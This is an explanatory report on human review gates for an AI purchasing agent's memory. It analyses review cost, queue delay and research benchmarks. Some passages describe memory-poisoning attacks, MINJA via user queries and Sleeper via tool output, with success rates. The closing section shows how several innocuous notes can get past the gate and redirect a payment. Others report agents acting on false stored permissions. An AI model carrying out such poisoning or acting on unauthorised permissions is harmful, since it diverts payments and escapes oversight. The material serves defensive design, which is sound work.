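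An audit has some advantages over separate confirmations. Reviewers see the entries side by side, so they can notice problems that no single change would reveal, such as two suppliers with the same bank account. They can also do the work at a planned time instead of answering requests all day. And because the memory is frozen, an attacker can't plant anything in it through the agent after the review.

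The drawback is that the agent stops learning. If the supplier changes its bank the day after the freeze, the correct number has to wait for the next review, and so do the new prices and delivery times that make up most of the 2,000 daily changes. Frozen notes about office software stay useful for months because the software changes slowly, but supplier details change every day. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent producing thousands of memory entries a day would quickly exhaust its reviewers, even at the faster speed. They suggest sampling entries in batches and setting stricter rules for some kinds of entry.

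A full audit makes most sense for the purchasing company just before it turns the gate on, when every existing account number needs confirmation anyway. After that, the company can confirm each critical change and audit samples of the rest.

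## What confirmation costs in delay, labour and lost updates

Confirming critical changes takes staff time and delays correct updates. Suppose the purchasing company's gate holds 60 of the 2,000 changes it receives each day, and a reviewer needs an average of four minutes to decide on each. (The company and these figures are invented.) The reviews take 60 × 4 = 240 minutes, or four hours a day, which is half of one clerk's working day. If every held change needed a second independent check, the work would fill the whole day.

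### How long a held change waits

Even a clerk who is busy only half the time will sometimes have a queue, because changes arrive irregularly and some calls take longer than others. A standard queueing model gives the average delay. It assumes that changes arrive at random during an eight-hour day, that review times vary widely (with an exponential distribution), and that one clerk handles changes in order of arrival.

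Let s be the average review time and u the share of the clerk's capacity in use. If a new change finds N others ahead of it on average, its mean time to a decision is T = s × (N + 1). N also equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, because the longer each change stays, the more of them are there at once. The arrival rate multiplied by s is u, so T = s + uT, and therefore:

T = s / (1 − u)

The clerk can handle 480 / 4 = 120 changes a day.

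| Held changes a day | Capacity in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 4 / 0.50 = 8 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4 / 0.10 = 40 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 4 / 0.05 = 80 minutes |

Going from 108 to 114 held changes adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the delay. At 120 or more, the queue keeps growing. A second clerk would cut the delay at 108 changes from 40 minutes to about five, but each clerk would be idle for more than half the day.

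A more careful review also delays every change waiting behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this extra waiting as part of the burden of each review. At 90 held changes a day, the mean time to a decision is 16 minutes if each review takes four minutes, and 80 minutes if each takes five.

These calculations assume that changes arrive only while the clerk is at work, but suppliers also send email at night and at weekends. Suppose changes arrive evenly through all 168 hours of the week, and the clerk works from Monday to Friday, eight hours a day. The office then closes for 16 hours on each of four weeknights and for 64 hours over the weekend. A change that arrives during a closed period waits half its length on average, so the mean wait for the office to open, over all changes, is:

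(4 × 16 × 8 + 64 × 32) / 168 ≈ 15 hours

The weekend accounts for four-fifths of this. With 60 changes held every day, including weekends, 160 are waiting on Monday morning. They need almost 11 hours of review, and the clerk doesn't catch up until the end of Tuesday. Over the whole week, an average of about 53 changes are waiting. Dividing this by 2.5 arrivals an hour gives a mean delay of about 21 hours. Weekend shifts would help only with changes that don't require a phone call, because most suppliers' offices are closed then too.

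Whether 21 hours is too long depends on what happens in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human decision with how long the action stays easy to undo. If the wait is longer, the review comes too late to be useful. For a new bank account, the deadline is the next payment to that supplier. If a genuine change arrives on Friday evening and the payment run starts early on Monday, the money goes to the old account. The clerk should review bank changes in order of payment date rather than order of arrival.

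### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay to good changes:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that a change is bad, r is the share of bad changes that reviewers catch, L is the loss from a bad change, c is the cost of a review, and d is the cost of delaying a good change. Suppose 0.2% of held changes are bad, reviewers catch 80% of them, a review costs $5 and a delay costs $20. The right-hand side is 5 + 0.998 × 20 = $24.96. On the left, p × r is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016, so review breaks even when L is 24.96 / 0.0016 = $15,600.

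Put another way, the company reviews 625 changes for every bad one it catches, and those 625 reviews cost $15,600. Four-fifths of this is the cost of delay, so making faster decisions could save more than hiring cheaper reviewers. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $15,600 |
| 2% of held changes are bad | About $1,540 |
| A delay costs $2 | About $4,370 |
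| Reviewers also refuse 2% of good changes, at $500 each | About $21,800 |
| Reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad changes, like Anthropic's testers | About $91,800 |

Reviewing bank account changes easily passes this test. If a bad change loses $123,000, the FBI's average for business email compromise in 2025, and the other costs keep their original values, review pays for itself even if only one change in 3,900 is bad. The company should use its own payment sizes where it can. A wrong discount rate might cost $3,000 before someone notices, and the supplier may refund most of that, so routine human review of every discount change would lose money.

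The costs in the formula also depend on how busy the reviewers are. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) divides the cost of sending a task to a person into a fixed review cost and a congestion cost that grows faster as the queue gets longer. Waiting grows in the same way at the purchasing company, where going from 60 to 66 held changes a day adds about 18 minutes of total waiting per extra change. Going from 108 to 114 adds 800 minutes per extra change, mostly for other changes in the queue. A field worth reviewing when the clerk has spare time may not be worth reviewing when the queue is nearly full.

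### What limits on memory cost an agent

Keeping information out of an agent's memory can also make the agent less useful. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, measured this with the MemGauge test framework. They gave agents useful information in one session and then asked a question that depended on it. In half of the comparison, they also gave the agents misleading information in another session before asking the question. They tested 11 models on 200 questions, using the MINJA attack, which works through a user's questions, and the Sleeper attack, which works through tool output.

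In one experiment, a model ranked pieces of each session by apparent usefulness, and the researchers stored only the highest-ranked. When they stored less than 30%, attacks almost never succeeded, but agents answered at most about 15–20% of questions correctly even without an attack. When they stored 30–50%, correct answers rose to roughly 20–42%, and attack success generally stayed below 10%. When they stored everything, attacks succeeded 37–64% of the time, while the gain in correct answers was levelling off.

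This suggests that an agent loses little by leaving out low-value material. The result is less helpful for bank accounts, because an account number is one short item that the store either accepts or rejects. A model ranking information for a purchasing agent would also rate a fraudulent account number as highly useful.

Zang and colleagues then stored every record from a fixed selection and compared rules for removing suspicious ones from use. Accuracy without an attack varied by 3–5% between the rules, while attack success varied by up to 62%. Quarantining records from untrusted sources almost eliminated the Sleeper attack but did little against MINJA, probably because its records come from a user.

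With one model, the MINJA attack and 500 background records in memory, the rules had these effects:

| Rule | Effect on attacks | Effect on correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine records from untrusted sources | Success fell from 52% to 37% | No change |
| Quarantine new numbers that conflict with trusted records | Larger fall | Down 8 percentage points |
| Keep only records that agree with verified outcomes | Larger fall | Down 6 percentage points |

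Like any consistency check, the rule about conflicting numbers would block every genuine change of bank account. MemGauge probably understates the harm from blocking such updates, because its background records were irrelevant to the questions and few questions would have depended on replacing an old value with a new one. The rule based on verified outcomes is closest to manual confirmation, but Zang and colleagues assumed that verification was complete and always right, and they present the rule as an upper bound on what this approach could achieve.

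They also turned on the built-in memory management of four real products, including Mem0 and LangMem. Attack success fell by 10.6 to 24.8 percentage points, while the change in correct answers ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.9. This is a good trade, but attacks still succeeded between 17.6% and 29.7% of the time, which is far too often for a fact like a supplier's bank details.

### Why fewer actions can complete more tasks

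*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that runs just before an agent acts on something it remembers. The gate, AMV-GUARD, identifies the stored facts that an action depends on and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. It then runs an automated check if the result could change the decision and the check is worth running. No human reviews anything, so the test measures lost actions but not reviewers' time.

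The main test used simulated tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The researchers let an agent build a memory, then in most cases changed something in the simulated world so that the memory was out of date.

| | No gate | AMV-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | 66.67% | 0% |
| Cases in which the agent acted | 100% | 44.17% |
| Tasks completed | 68.23% | 73.91% |

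The agent completed more tasks while acting less often because the gate allowed safe actions and gave the agent a chance to correct or drop others. One-third of the original actions were safe, and the gate allowed all of them. In about 11% of cases, a check revealed the outdated fact and the agent took a corrected action. In another 31.83%, the agent finished after the check without acting, which counted as success if the task was already complete. The gate refused the action in the remaining 24%.

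The comparison also overstates how well the agent without a gate performed. It completed 68.23% of tasks and caused harm in 68.75%, so it did both in at least 37%. AMV-GUARD reduced total harm to 7.03%. The remaining harm included cases where the agent had misunderstood the task, which checking its memory couldn't fix.

Task completion didn't improve everywhere. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another of the three models tested, it fell from 77.19% to 70.16%. On AppWorld, a different set of simulated tasks, AMV-GUARD reduced harmful actions from 18.95% to 7.89%, but completion fell from 35.5% to 28% and the gate stopped about three in ten safe actions. The AppWorld test had only 100 tasks, so those differences are uncertain.

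In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the memory and the action the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. The gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. No high-loss cases ended in a harmful action, but 64.2% of medium-loss cases did.

Wang and colleagues also show mathematically that a check is useful only when its result could change the decision. Suppose that 0.2% of new bank accounts are false, postponing a payment costs $500, and the available check correctly identifies 80% of both genuine and false accounts. If an account passes the check, the chance that it is false falls to 0.05%. If the check raises an alarm, that chance rises only to 0.8%, because most alarms concern genuine accounts.

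The check can be worth buying only for payments between about $63,000 and about $1 million. Below that range, the expected loss is under $500 even after an alarm, so the company would pay regardless of the result. Above it, the expected loss is over $500 even if the account passes the check, so the company would always postpone. A phone call to a known number is more useful because it should raise far fewer false alarms.

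### Flagged Revisions on Wikipedia

Several language editions of Wikipedia hold some edits for human review using Flagged Revisions, software that divides editors into trusted and untrusted groups. Edits by trusted editors appear immediately, while those by newcomers and people without accounts wait for a reviewer, as under English Wikipedia's pending changes protection. The reviewer can accept an edit, undo it or correct it before publishing. German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments, before it automatically trusts an editor.

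Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions for a year before and a year after each one introduced the system. They measured changes in standard deviations so that large and small editions counted equally. The number of bad edits (those that someone later undid) that became visible fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.27 overall. Some of this fall is automatic, because an edit that reviewers undo in the queue never becomes visible.

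The system didn't clearly improve the quality of the edits people submitted. Likewise, a company should expect fraudulent emails to keep arriving after it starts requiring manual confirmation.

Critics had feared that delays would drive contributors away. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this result is no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so it probably stands. They found no clear fall among newly registered editors. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return. For registered users whose first edits were not published, the return rate fell by an estimated 2% from 67%. The study could easily have missed moderate effects because it could reliably detect only immediate changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in each edition's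 activity.

Suppliers have a stronger reason than Wikipedia's volunteers to keep sending updates, because they want to get paid. The company's own buyers may be more like the volunteers, and may stop submitting corrections if these disappear into a queue.

The delays varied enormously between editions. Wikimedia's *Baseline*, an analysis of the review backlog, includes this snapshot from February 2024:

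| Edition | Edits waiting | Median age of waiting edits | Median review time for edits reviewed in 2023 | Average reviewers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6,937 | 9 days | 3.9 hours | 2,472 |
| Russian | 372,266 | 1 year 9 months | 4.6 hours | 752 |
| Indonesian | 1,011 | 3 years 7 months | 2.1 hours | 22 |
| English | 4 | 1.4 hours | 13 minutes | 231 |

The Russian edition's review times are almost as short as the German edition's, but they include only edits that somebody reviewed. Hundreds of thousands of others were still waiting, and an update that waits for almost two years is lost for most practical purposes. The purchasing company's average time to a decision could be misleading in the same way if its clerks decided the easy changes quickly and left the rest, so the company should also track the age of the changes still waiting.

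English Wikipedia avoids the problem by using a similar system on far fewer pages. Its *Template:Pending Changes backlog* labels a queue of 18 pages "very high".

Even in a well-staffed queue, some edits can wait far longer than most. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* for June 2024 give a median wait of 29 minutes for edits by people who weren't logged in, but a mean of almost 27 hours. One edit in 20 waited more than three and a half days. In 2009, after German editors had reviewed every existing article once, their backlog fell from about 14,000 to under 4,600 in a week, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2009). They hoped to keep the longest wait to five days, but in June 2024 the oldest unreviewed edit on each waiting page was almost 13 days old on average.

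The Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting requests from other editions to install the software in April 2017. Tran and colleagues attribute this to technical problems and the high staffing costs of configuring and maintaining it.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Organisations that can't keep up with human review may start to bypass it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose developers were using AI to write more code. The share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, not by speeding it up. These figures don't show whether more errors got through.

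A company can instead set its reviewers' workload in advance. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on total review time, set below the workload at which reviewers begin to make more mistakes. If K is the cap for a day, A is the review time that new changes need and Q is the current backlog, the next day's backlog is max(0, Q + A − K). The cap protects the quality of reviews but doesn't limit the delay. If the cap is four hours a day and new changes need five, the backlog after 20 working days is 20 hours of work, or 300 changes at four minutes each.

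There are several ways to bring the work back under the cap:

| Method | What it saves | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tags | Labour and delay | Protection for the fields it untags |
| Batching | Repeated calls and interruptions | Speed, and some independence between checks |
| Time limits | Old items in the queue | Safety if changes pass automatically, good updates if they fail |
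| Sampling | Most of the labour | Most of the protection |
| Automated first review | Labour on changes that look safe | Bad changes that the software clears |

Removing tags helps most when reviewers are close to full capacity. Reducing the held changes from 114 to 96 a day cuts the mean time to a decision from 80 minutes to 20. The company can apply the break-even test to each field and remove tags first from those that fail it by the widest margin. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping people for high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones.

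It works best to batch changes by supplier. If the 60 held changes come from 40 suppliers, one four-minute call to each supplier takes 160 minutes, compared with 240 for a separate call about each change. But if a fraudster answers the call, every change in that batch is compromised. Reviewing all changes once a day also adds an average delay of 12 hours when they arrive around the clock, even if the company works every day. The form should still require a separate decision on each change.

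A time limit should never cause the gate to accept a critical change. With a 48-hour limit, a fraudulent change arriving just after the office closed on Friday would take effect on Sunday, before any clerk had seen it. Someone could also flood the queue with harmless changes and wait for the limit to pass. Refusing changes when the time runs out is safer, but it discards genuine updates, and the supplier may not know to resend the notice. The company should use the limit to alert a manager while the change stays on hold.

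Sampling is a poor way to save money on reviewing changes to bank accounts. If the clerk reviews a random tenth of the changes, labour and the number of bad changes caught both fall by 90%. The break-even test gives the same result for every change of the same kind, so if one review is worth its cost, the others usually are too, unless the queue is nearly full. Sampling works better for the 1,940 changes a day that the gate doesn't hold. Checking 20 of them takes 80 minutes and shows which untagged fields contain more errors than the company expected.

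Automated first review can save a lot of money, but only if the software rarely clears a bad change. Suppose it clears 30 of the 60 changes held each day, which saves about $750 a day in labour and delay. At a bad-change rate of 0.2%, the company receives one bad change about every eight days. If the software clears 5% of the bad changes, the savings exceed the added losses as long as each bad change costs less than about $156,000. If it clears 20%, that limit drops to about $39,000.

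The software's own estimate of its accuracy is a weak basis for this decision. When Wang and colleagues used a model's raw confidence in AMV-GUARD, the gate ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. After they adjusted the confidence using known outcomes, the gate allowed none in the same test. A purchasing company that sees one fraudulent account every few months would need years to collect enough outcomes to do the same.

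Software can also save time while leaving every decision to the clerk. If it finds the last confirmed phone number, opens the signed contract and fills in the supplier's details, the average review might take three minutes instead of four. At 108 held changes a day, this would cut the mean time to a decision from 40 minutes to about nine.

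## When the protected fact is the wrong one

The main objection to the write gate is that it protects wrong values as firmly as correct ones. A protected value can be wrong because it was wrong when the company tagged it, because the world has changed since, or because a needed update failed or a reviewer rejected it.

Suppose a fraudster gets the supplier's account number changed a week before the gate goes live. The company then tags the false number as critical, and the gate treats the real supplier's email asking to restore the old number like any other outside message that contradicts the knowledge base. Confirming every critical value by phone before turning on the gate would catch the false number, provided the call reaches the real supplier.

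A change in the world is harder to catch because it may not arrive as a proposed change. The supplier's bank might announce that it is closing all business accounts in June. The announcement doesn't mention the supplier, so the writer proposes nothing and the gate has nothing to hold. *STALE* (2026) tests agents on this kind of problem, in which a new observation makes an old memory obsolete without referring to it. *PACMI* (2026) points out that searching by relevance doesn't help, because an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to the question.

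Removing the gate would not make the supplier file current, because updates also fail often without one. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared eight memory systems on HaluMem, a benchmark built from long conversations. The best system made 47% of the needed updates correctly and the worst made 2%. Nearly all the failures were omissions, and invented content made up less than 5% for every system.

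### Why resistance to change is not evidence

Belief revision, a branch of logic, studies which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts old ones. In 1988 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, so that the least entrenched go first. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) lists three of the conditions on such a ranking:

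- **Transitivity:** If A is no more entrenched than B, and B is no more entrenched than C, then A is no more entrenched than C.
- **Dominance:** If A implies B, then A is no more entrenched than B, because anyone who gives up B must also give up A.
- **Conjunctiveness:** The combined belief "A and B" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts.

Dominance and conjunctiveness together make a combined belief exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part, much as the least-authority rule gives a claim the tier of its weakest source. Dominance also means that whatever a protected fact implies needs at least as much protection as the fact itself. For example, "the supplier has account 2208 at Northern Bank" implies "the supplier has an account at Northern Bank". If the company tags the account number but not the bank's name, an ordinary email can change the name and make the file contradict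 itself.

In the classical theory, only logical truths are immune to revision. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) describes a variant in which the believer can also mark other beliefs as irrevocable. A read-only account number is similar, because the system treats it as beyond doubt even though nobody has proved it.

Entrenchment depends on the believer's other beliefs. *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008) explains it as how far the believer's picture of the world can shift before the belief becomes false. A false account number can become deeply entrenched because, after a year, it appears in payment records, notices and reports that would all conflict with a correction. But the number in all of them came from the same field, so they are no evidence that it is right.

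Surviving a challenge is evidence that a value is correct only if a wrong value would have been less likely to survive. If the gate automatically refuses 40 emails proposing a new account, the old number survives whether or not it is correct, so the odds that it is correct stay the same. Suppose instead that a clerk calls the supplier, and such calls leave a correct number in place 99% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the old number survives one call, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 0.99/0.20, or about five. The supplier file should therefore record when someone last checked a value, because neither the value's age nor its tag is a sign of accuracy.

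### Permissions that go wrong without an attacker

Cerruti and colleagues built EAL-BENCH to test how well agents' memories keep track of permissions when there is no attacker. A writer model turns a company's messages into a memory. The *executor*, the model that takes actions, then receives a request and the memory, but not the messages. A ledger hidden from both models replays the valid approvals and cancellations in order and determines whether the request was authorised.

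In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches only. A purchasing system later lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments, which the ledger forbids.

The test has 36 cases across procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with 132 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differ in one detail, such as the amount or the date, that makes one authorised and the other not. Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given perfectly accurate memories, both executors carried out every authorised request and no unauthorised one, so later failures were mostly due to the memories.

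The writers kept either free text or typed memory, which has fixed fields for details such as the buyer and the spending limit. Some read the whole history at once. Others worked incrementally, updating the previous memory from each new block of messages. These are averages over the three domains:

| How the writer kept the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
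|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Typed, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, incremental | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, incremental | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed, rebuilt from the full history every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |

With incremental typed memory, the stored permissions wrongly covered 10.5% of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity, 25.9% in procurement and 45.4% in finance. When the memory contained such a false permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the false memories with correct ones, the executors carried out only one of the same 390 unauthorised requests.

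In procurement and finance, the usual cause was someone without authority repeating an old permission. In a separate experiment, histories differed only in how often a colleague or a status message restated a permission that had since changed. False authority formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when there were no restatements, 17.5% when there were two and 13.4% when there were four.

An agent's own records can have the same effect. When the researchers fed the executor's action log back to the writer, the writer created 171 permission records based only on that log, compared with four in a control test with neutral messages. It often mistook a refused or escalated request for an approval. Authorised actions fell 14.3 percentage points below the control after three rounds, so the feedback damaged valid permissions too.

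The results show that a competent executor offers little protection once a false permission is in the store. They don't measure how often real companies have this problem, because the cases are synthetic and have unusually clear rules about who can approve what.

### How a rejected update keeps an old permission alive

Most of the cybersecurity failures had a different cause. A duty officer sends a signed message that replaces the whole list of permissions, cancelling an old one and granting a new one. The writer reads it but produces an update that exceeds the size limit or contains an invalid edit. The software rejects the update and allows one more attempt. If that also fails, the software keeps the previous memory, so the cancelled permission remains active.

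Cerruti and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which had mixed results. They told the writer to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. With incremental typed memory, the instruction cut unauthorised actions in finance to 11.8%, compared with 45.9% without it, and in procurement to 8.5%, compared with 26.6%. In both domains the writers had been relying on the wrong sources. In cybersecurity, unauthorised actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%. The writers there had seldom relied on the wrong sources, and with the instruction, they produced more updates that the software rejected.

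In a smaller cybersecurity test with four writers, doubling the memory limit cut unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6% without the instruction, but only from 14.5% to 8.2% with it. The remaining rejections were all for malformed updates, and Cerruti and colleagues couldn't explain why the instruction made these more common.

They also tried two changes to the memory system. One, *source filtering*, deleted a permission if any message it cited came from someone who couldn't grant it. Across all requests, this cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorised actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. In procurement, only 12.8% of authorised requests went through, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague's message. The least-authority rule has the same weakness when a record cites more sources than it needs. The purchasing company should therefore link each permission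 directly to its confirmation and keep related messages in a separate field.

With *Event-based memory*, the writers only had to list what had changed, and ordinary code computed the current permissions from the list. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, and authorised ones from 93.0% to 68.6%. The code worked perfectly when it received a correct list, but the writers often left changes out. A missed approval blocked valid work, and a missed cancellation left an old permission in force.

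### Restrictions at once, expansions on hold

A hold keeps the old value, which is safe when the proposed change would allow something new but dangerous when it would take a permission away. Suppose a manager asks to replace Pat with Lee as the approver of payments to the supplier because Pat is under investigation. If the gate holds the whole request, Pat can keep approving payments.

The remedy is to apply restrictions immediately and hold expansions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar design by Zhu and Wang, in which a user's stated intent can reduce what an agent's tools may do during a session but never expand it.

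For the purchasing company, the gate immediately permits only the actions that the store permits now and would still permit after the change. It holds any action that the change would newly permit.

| Proposed change | At once | On hold |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the payment limit to $10,000 | The lower limit | Nothing |
| Delete the payment limit | Nothing | The deletion |
| Replace Pat with Lee as approver | Pat's removal | Lee's appointment |
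| Replace account 2208 with 4471 | A stop on payments to 2208 | Payments to 4471 |

The second row shows why the gate has to compare permissions instead of looking for words such as "delete". The last row shows how someone could abuse the rule. One account is valid before the change and a different one after it, with no overlap, so P ∩ P′ is empty and the supplier gets no money. A fraudster whose email fails to divert a payment could still block it, and so could a competitor who wants the supplier to lose patience with the company.

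Suppose a false stop costs $500 and stopping payment after a genuine warning saves the supplier's next payment of $18,400. An immediate stop is worthwhile if at least 2.6% of such messages (500/18,900), or about one in 38, are genuine. But an attacker can lower that share by sending more false warnings. Sending a hundred of them about different suppliers would cost the attacker almost nothing, and the resulting stops would cost the company $50,000.

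The company should therefore let only a short list of authenticated employees impose an immediate stop. A warning from outside should only flag the account, like any other held change, and move the case to the front of the review queue. An employee's stop should apply to one supplier and end after one working day unless someone else on the list confirms it. Otherwise a dishonest employee could use repeated stops to pressure a supplier.

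Some restrictions also concentrate power. Removing three of four payment approvers reduces the number of people who can release money, but it leaves every decision to the fourth. The gate should hold any removal that would leave fewer than two approvers or reviewers, unless a manager names a temporary replacement from a list the company has already confirmed. If Pat is the only approver for this supplier, the replacement has to be ready before Pat is removed, or valid payments will stop.

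### Review dates

*Always-On Agents* warns that an agent may keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism detecting it. A review date makes someone check even if no message has arrived. In the case of the bank's closure announcement, a clerk would eventually call the supplier and learn about the closure.

The best interval depends on how often changes go unnoticed and how much they cost. Let c be the cost of a review, m the number of missed changes a year, h the yearly cost of leaving a wrong value in place, and T the time between reviews in years. A missed change stays in the file for an average of T/2, so the yearly cost is:

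c/T + m × h × T/2

The combined yearly cost of reviews and outdated facts is lowest when the time between reviews is T = √(2c/(mh)), where c is the cost of a review, m is the number of missed changes per year, and h is the expected yearly loss from an outdated fact. Suppose reviewing a payment approver costs $5, the company misses one change every ten years, and an outdated approver causes expected losses of $1,000 a year. The best interval is √(10/100), or about 0.32 years, which is just under four months.

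| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of wrong values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $60 | $4 | $64 |
| Four months | $15 | $17 | $32 |
| One year | $5 | $50 | $55 |

The calculation assumes that a review always finds the error and that nothing else does. A bank account number often needs fewer scheduled reviews, because a payment to a closed account may come back. The company should review the number immediately when a payment is returned.

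When a review is overdue, permissions and facts need different treatment. A permission to approve payments can expire if another approver is available, because expiry only restricts what people can do. The account number should stay in force with a warning, because removing it would stop valid payments. Staff need a reminder well before either review is due, or a reviewer's holiday could halt purchasing.

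### Emergency changes

Suppose the supplier calls on Friday afternoon to say that its bank has frozen account 2208. The supplier needs that day's $18,400 payment to pay its staff and asks the company to send it to account 4471. Changing the account through the ordinary queue would take until Monday.

An emergency route can let a manager handle the request immediately, but it shouldn't skip the call to a known number, because fraudsters also claim that payments are urgent. If the supplier confirms the account on that call, the manager can approve a single payment of a stated amount. The approval expires that evening, and the supplier file keeps 2208, with a warning, until two people complete the full confirmation. On Monday someone else reviews the call record and the payment.

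A later review can't always undo the damage. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that separates reversible actions from irreversible ones and checks the memory before allowing an irreversible action. They acknowledge that their fixed categories can't handle an action such as a refund, which becomes irreversible when it settles. A bank transfer has the same problem, because the money may be gone by Monday. The company should limit emergency payments to an amount it can afford to lose. If $18,400 is too much, it can pay part of the amount or wait. The emergency route can have looser limits for a discount rate, because a refund is still possible after Monday's review.

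An emergency change can also conflict with work in progress. Suppose a clerk opened the supplier's record at 4:30, the manager changed it at 5:00, and the clerk submits an update at 5:10. MemTX would reject the clerk's update, whatever the clerk's authority, because it is based on an outdated version. This stops the clerk from accidentally undoing the manager's change, but the clerk may have had the correct information. The gate should return the update to the clerk with the reason and the new value, so that a second call can determine which value is correct.

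### Rebuilding from the log

EAL-BENCH shows that rebuilding a memory from its history can remove errors that incremental updates would carry forward, but in a small procurement test the benefit depended on timing. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the writer rebuilt the memory after the last misleading messages. When two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, the rate was 48.1%, no better than the 38.0% without any rebuild. A company can't know which misleading message will be the last. Rebuilding every three blocks also made the writers read between 1.2 and 3.0 times as much text.

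The purchasing company can avoid most of this difficulty for critical facts because its reviewers record confirmations on a form, which ordinary code can read without using a model to interpret a conversation. Every night, the code can replay the confirmed changes in order and compare the result with the supplier file. If the log contains a confirmed change from account 2208 to account 4471 but the file still shows 2208, the update failed, and the code can alert a clerk.

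The same check would find an approver whose removal never took effect. It would miss a false account number that someone confirmed by mistake, because replaying the confirmation produces the same number. It would also miss a correct change that a reviewer refused. The log therefore needs to keep refused changes and the reasons for refusal, and someone other than the original reviewer should recheck a refusal when the supplier sends the request again.

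### Rolling back what followed from a bad fact

Correcting the account number doesn't correct what the agent has already concluded from it. Suppose the company confirmed account 4471, paid $18,400 into it, and then learned that it belonged to a fraudster. The store may now contain two entries that depend on the false number: a note that the supplier's invoices are settled, and a plan to place a larger order because the account is in good standing.

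Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a way to repair such conclusions:

1. Follow the provenance links from the bad fact to everything derived from it.
2. Withdraw all of these items from use.
3. Rebuild those that still have enough valid support, starting with the ones that others depend on.
4. Check each rebuilt item before returning it to use.

In simulated deletions, corrections and software changes, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available. At least 92% of the later actions used invalid information. MEMOREPAIR reduced both figures to zero when its provenance records were complete, because it withdraws every linked item before repairing anything. It restored 5.1% to 45.1% of the items it could try to rebuild, so much of the withdrawn material stayed out of use.

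The purchasing company would withdraw the settled-invoice note and the order plan. The supplier's 30-day payment term would stay, because it comes from the signed contract. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) extends this kind of repair to an agent's plans and tool use, keeping the steps that have independent support and repeating those that don't. The payment is harder to undo. MemTX only logs that a reversible action needs to be undone, or that an irreversible one has already taken effect, so a person still has to call the bank and tell the supplier that it hasn't been paid.

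Rolling back a discount rate would be more disruptive, because the rate affects nine of the ten items in the purchasing graph. Withdrawing all nine would stop orders and payments while the agent recalculated the items. Skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but left every affected item in use until the repair was complete. The company could let small orders continue at the last confirmed rate and hold the large ones. It should also require confirmation before a rollback of this size, since a false report about a correct rate could otherwise stop purchasing.

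The method depends heavily on complete records. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link hides everything beyond it, and the results are close to those for a chain of 19 links, which would break about 17% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹) if each link had a 1% chance of being lost.

If the false fact is an account number, the company can also search every record for it. This would find copies in spreadsheets or old notes even if nobody recorded where they came from. It would miss conclusions that don't contain the number, such as "all invoices settled", so a clerk should also go through the supplier's records from the date the false number took effect.

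## Testing the gate and finding what it cannot see

A write gate checks each proposed change when it arrives, so it can miss harm that depends on later facts or tasks. Suppose the purchasing agent stores three notes over two months. They record that the supplier has joined a larger group, that the group's finance office handles its members' invoices, and that the office's account number ends in 4471. None of the notes changes the supplier's bank account field, so the gate accepts all three. When the next invoice arrives, an agent that reads the notes together may pay the account ending in 4471.

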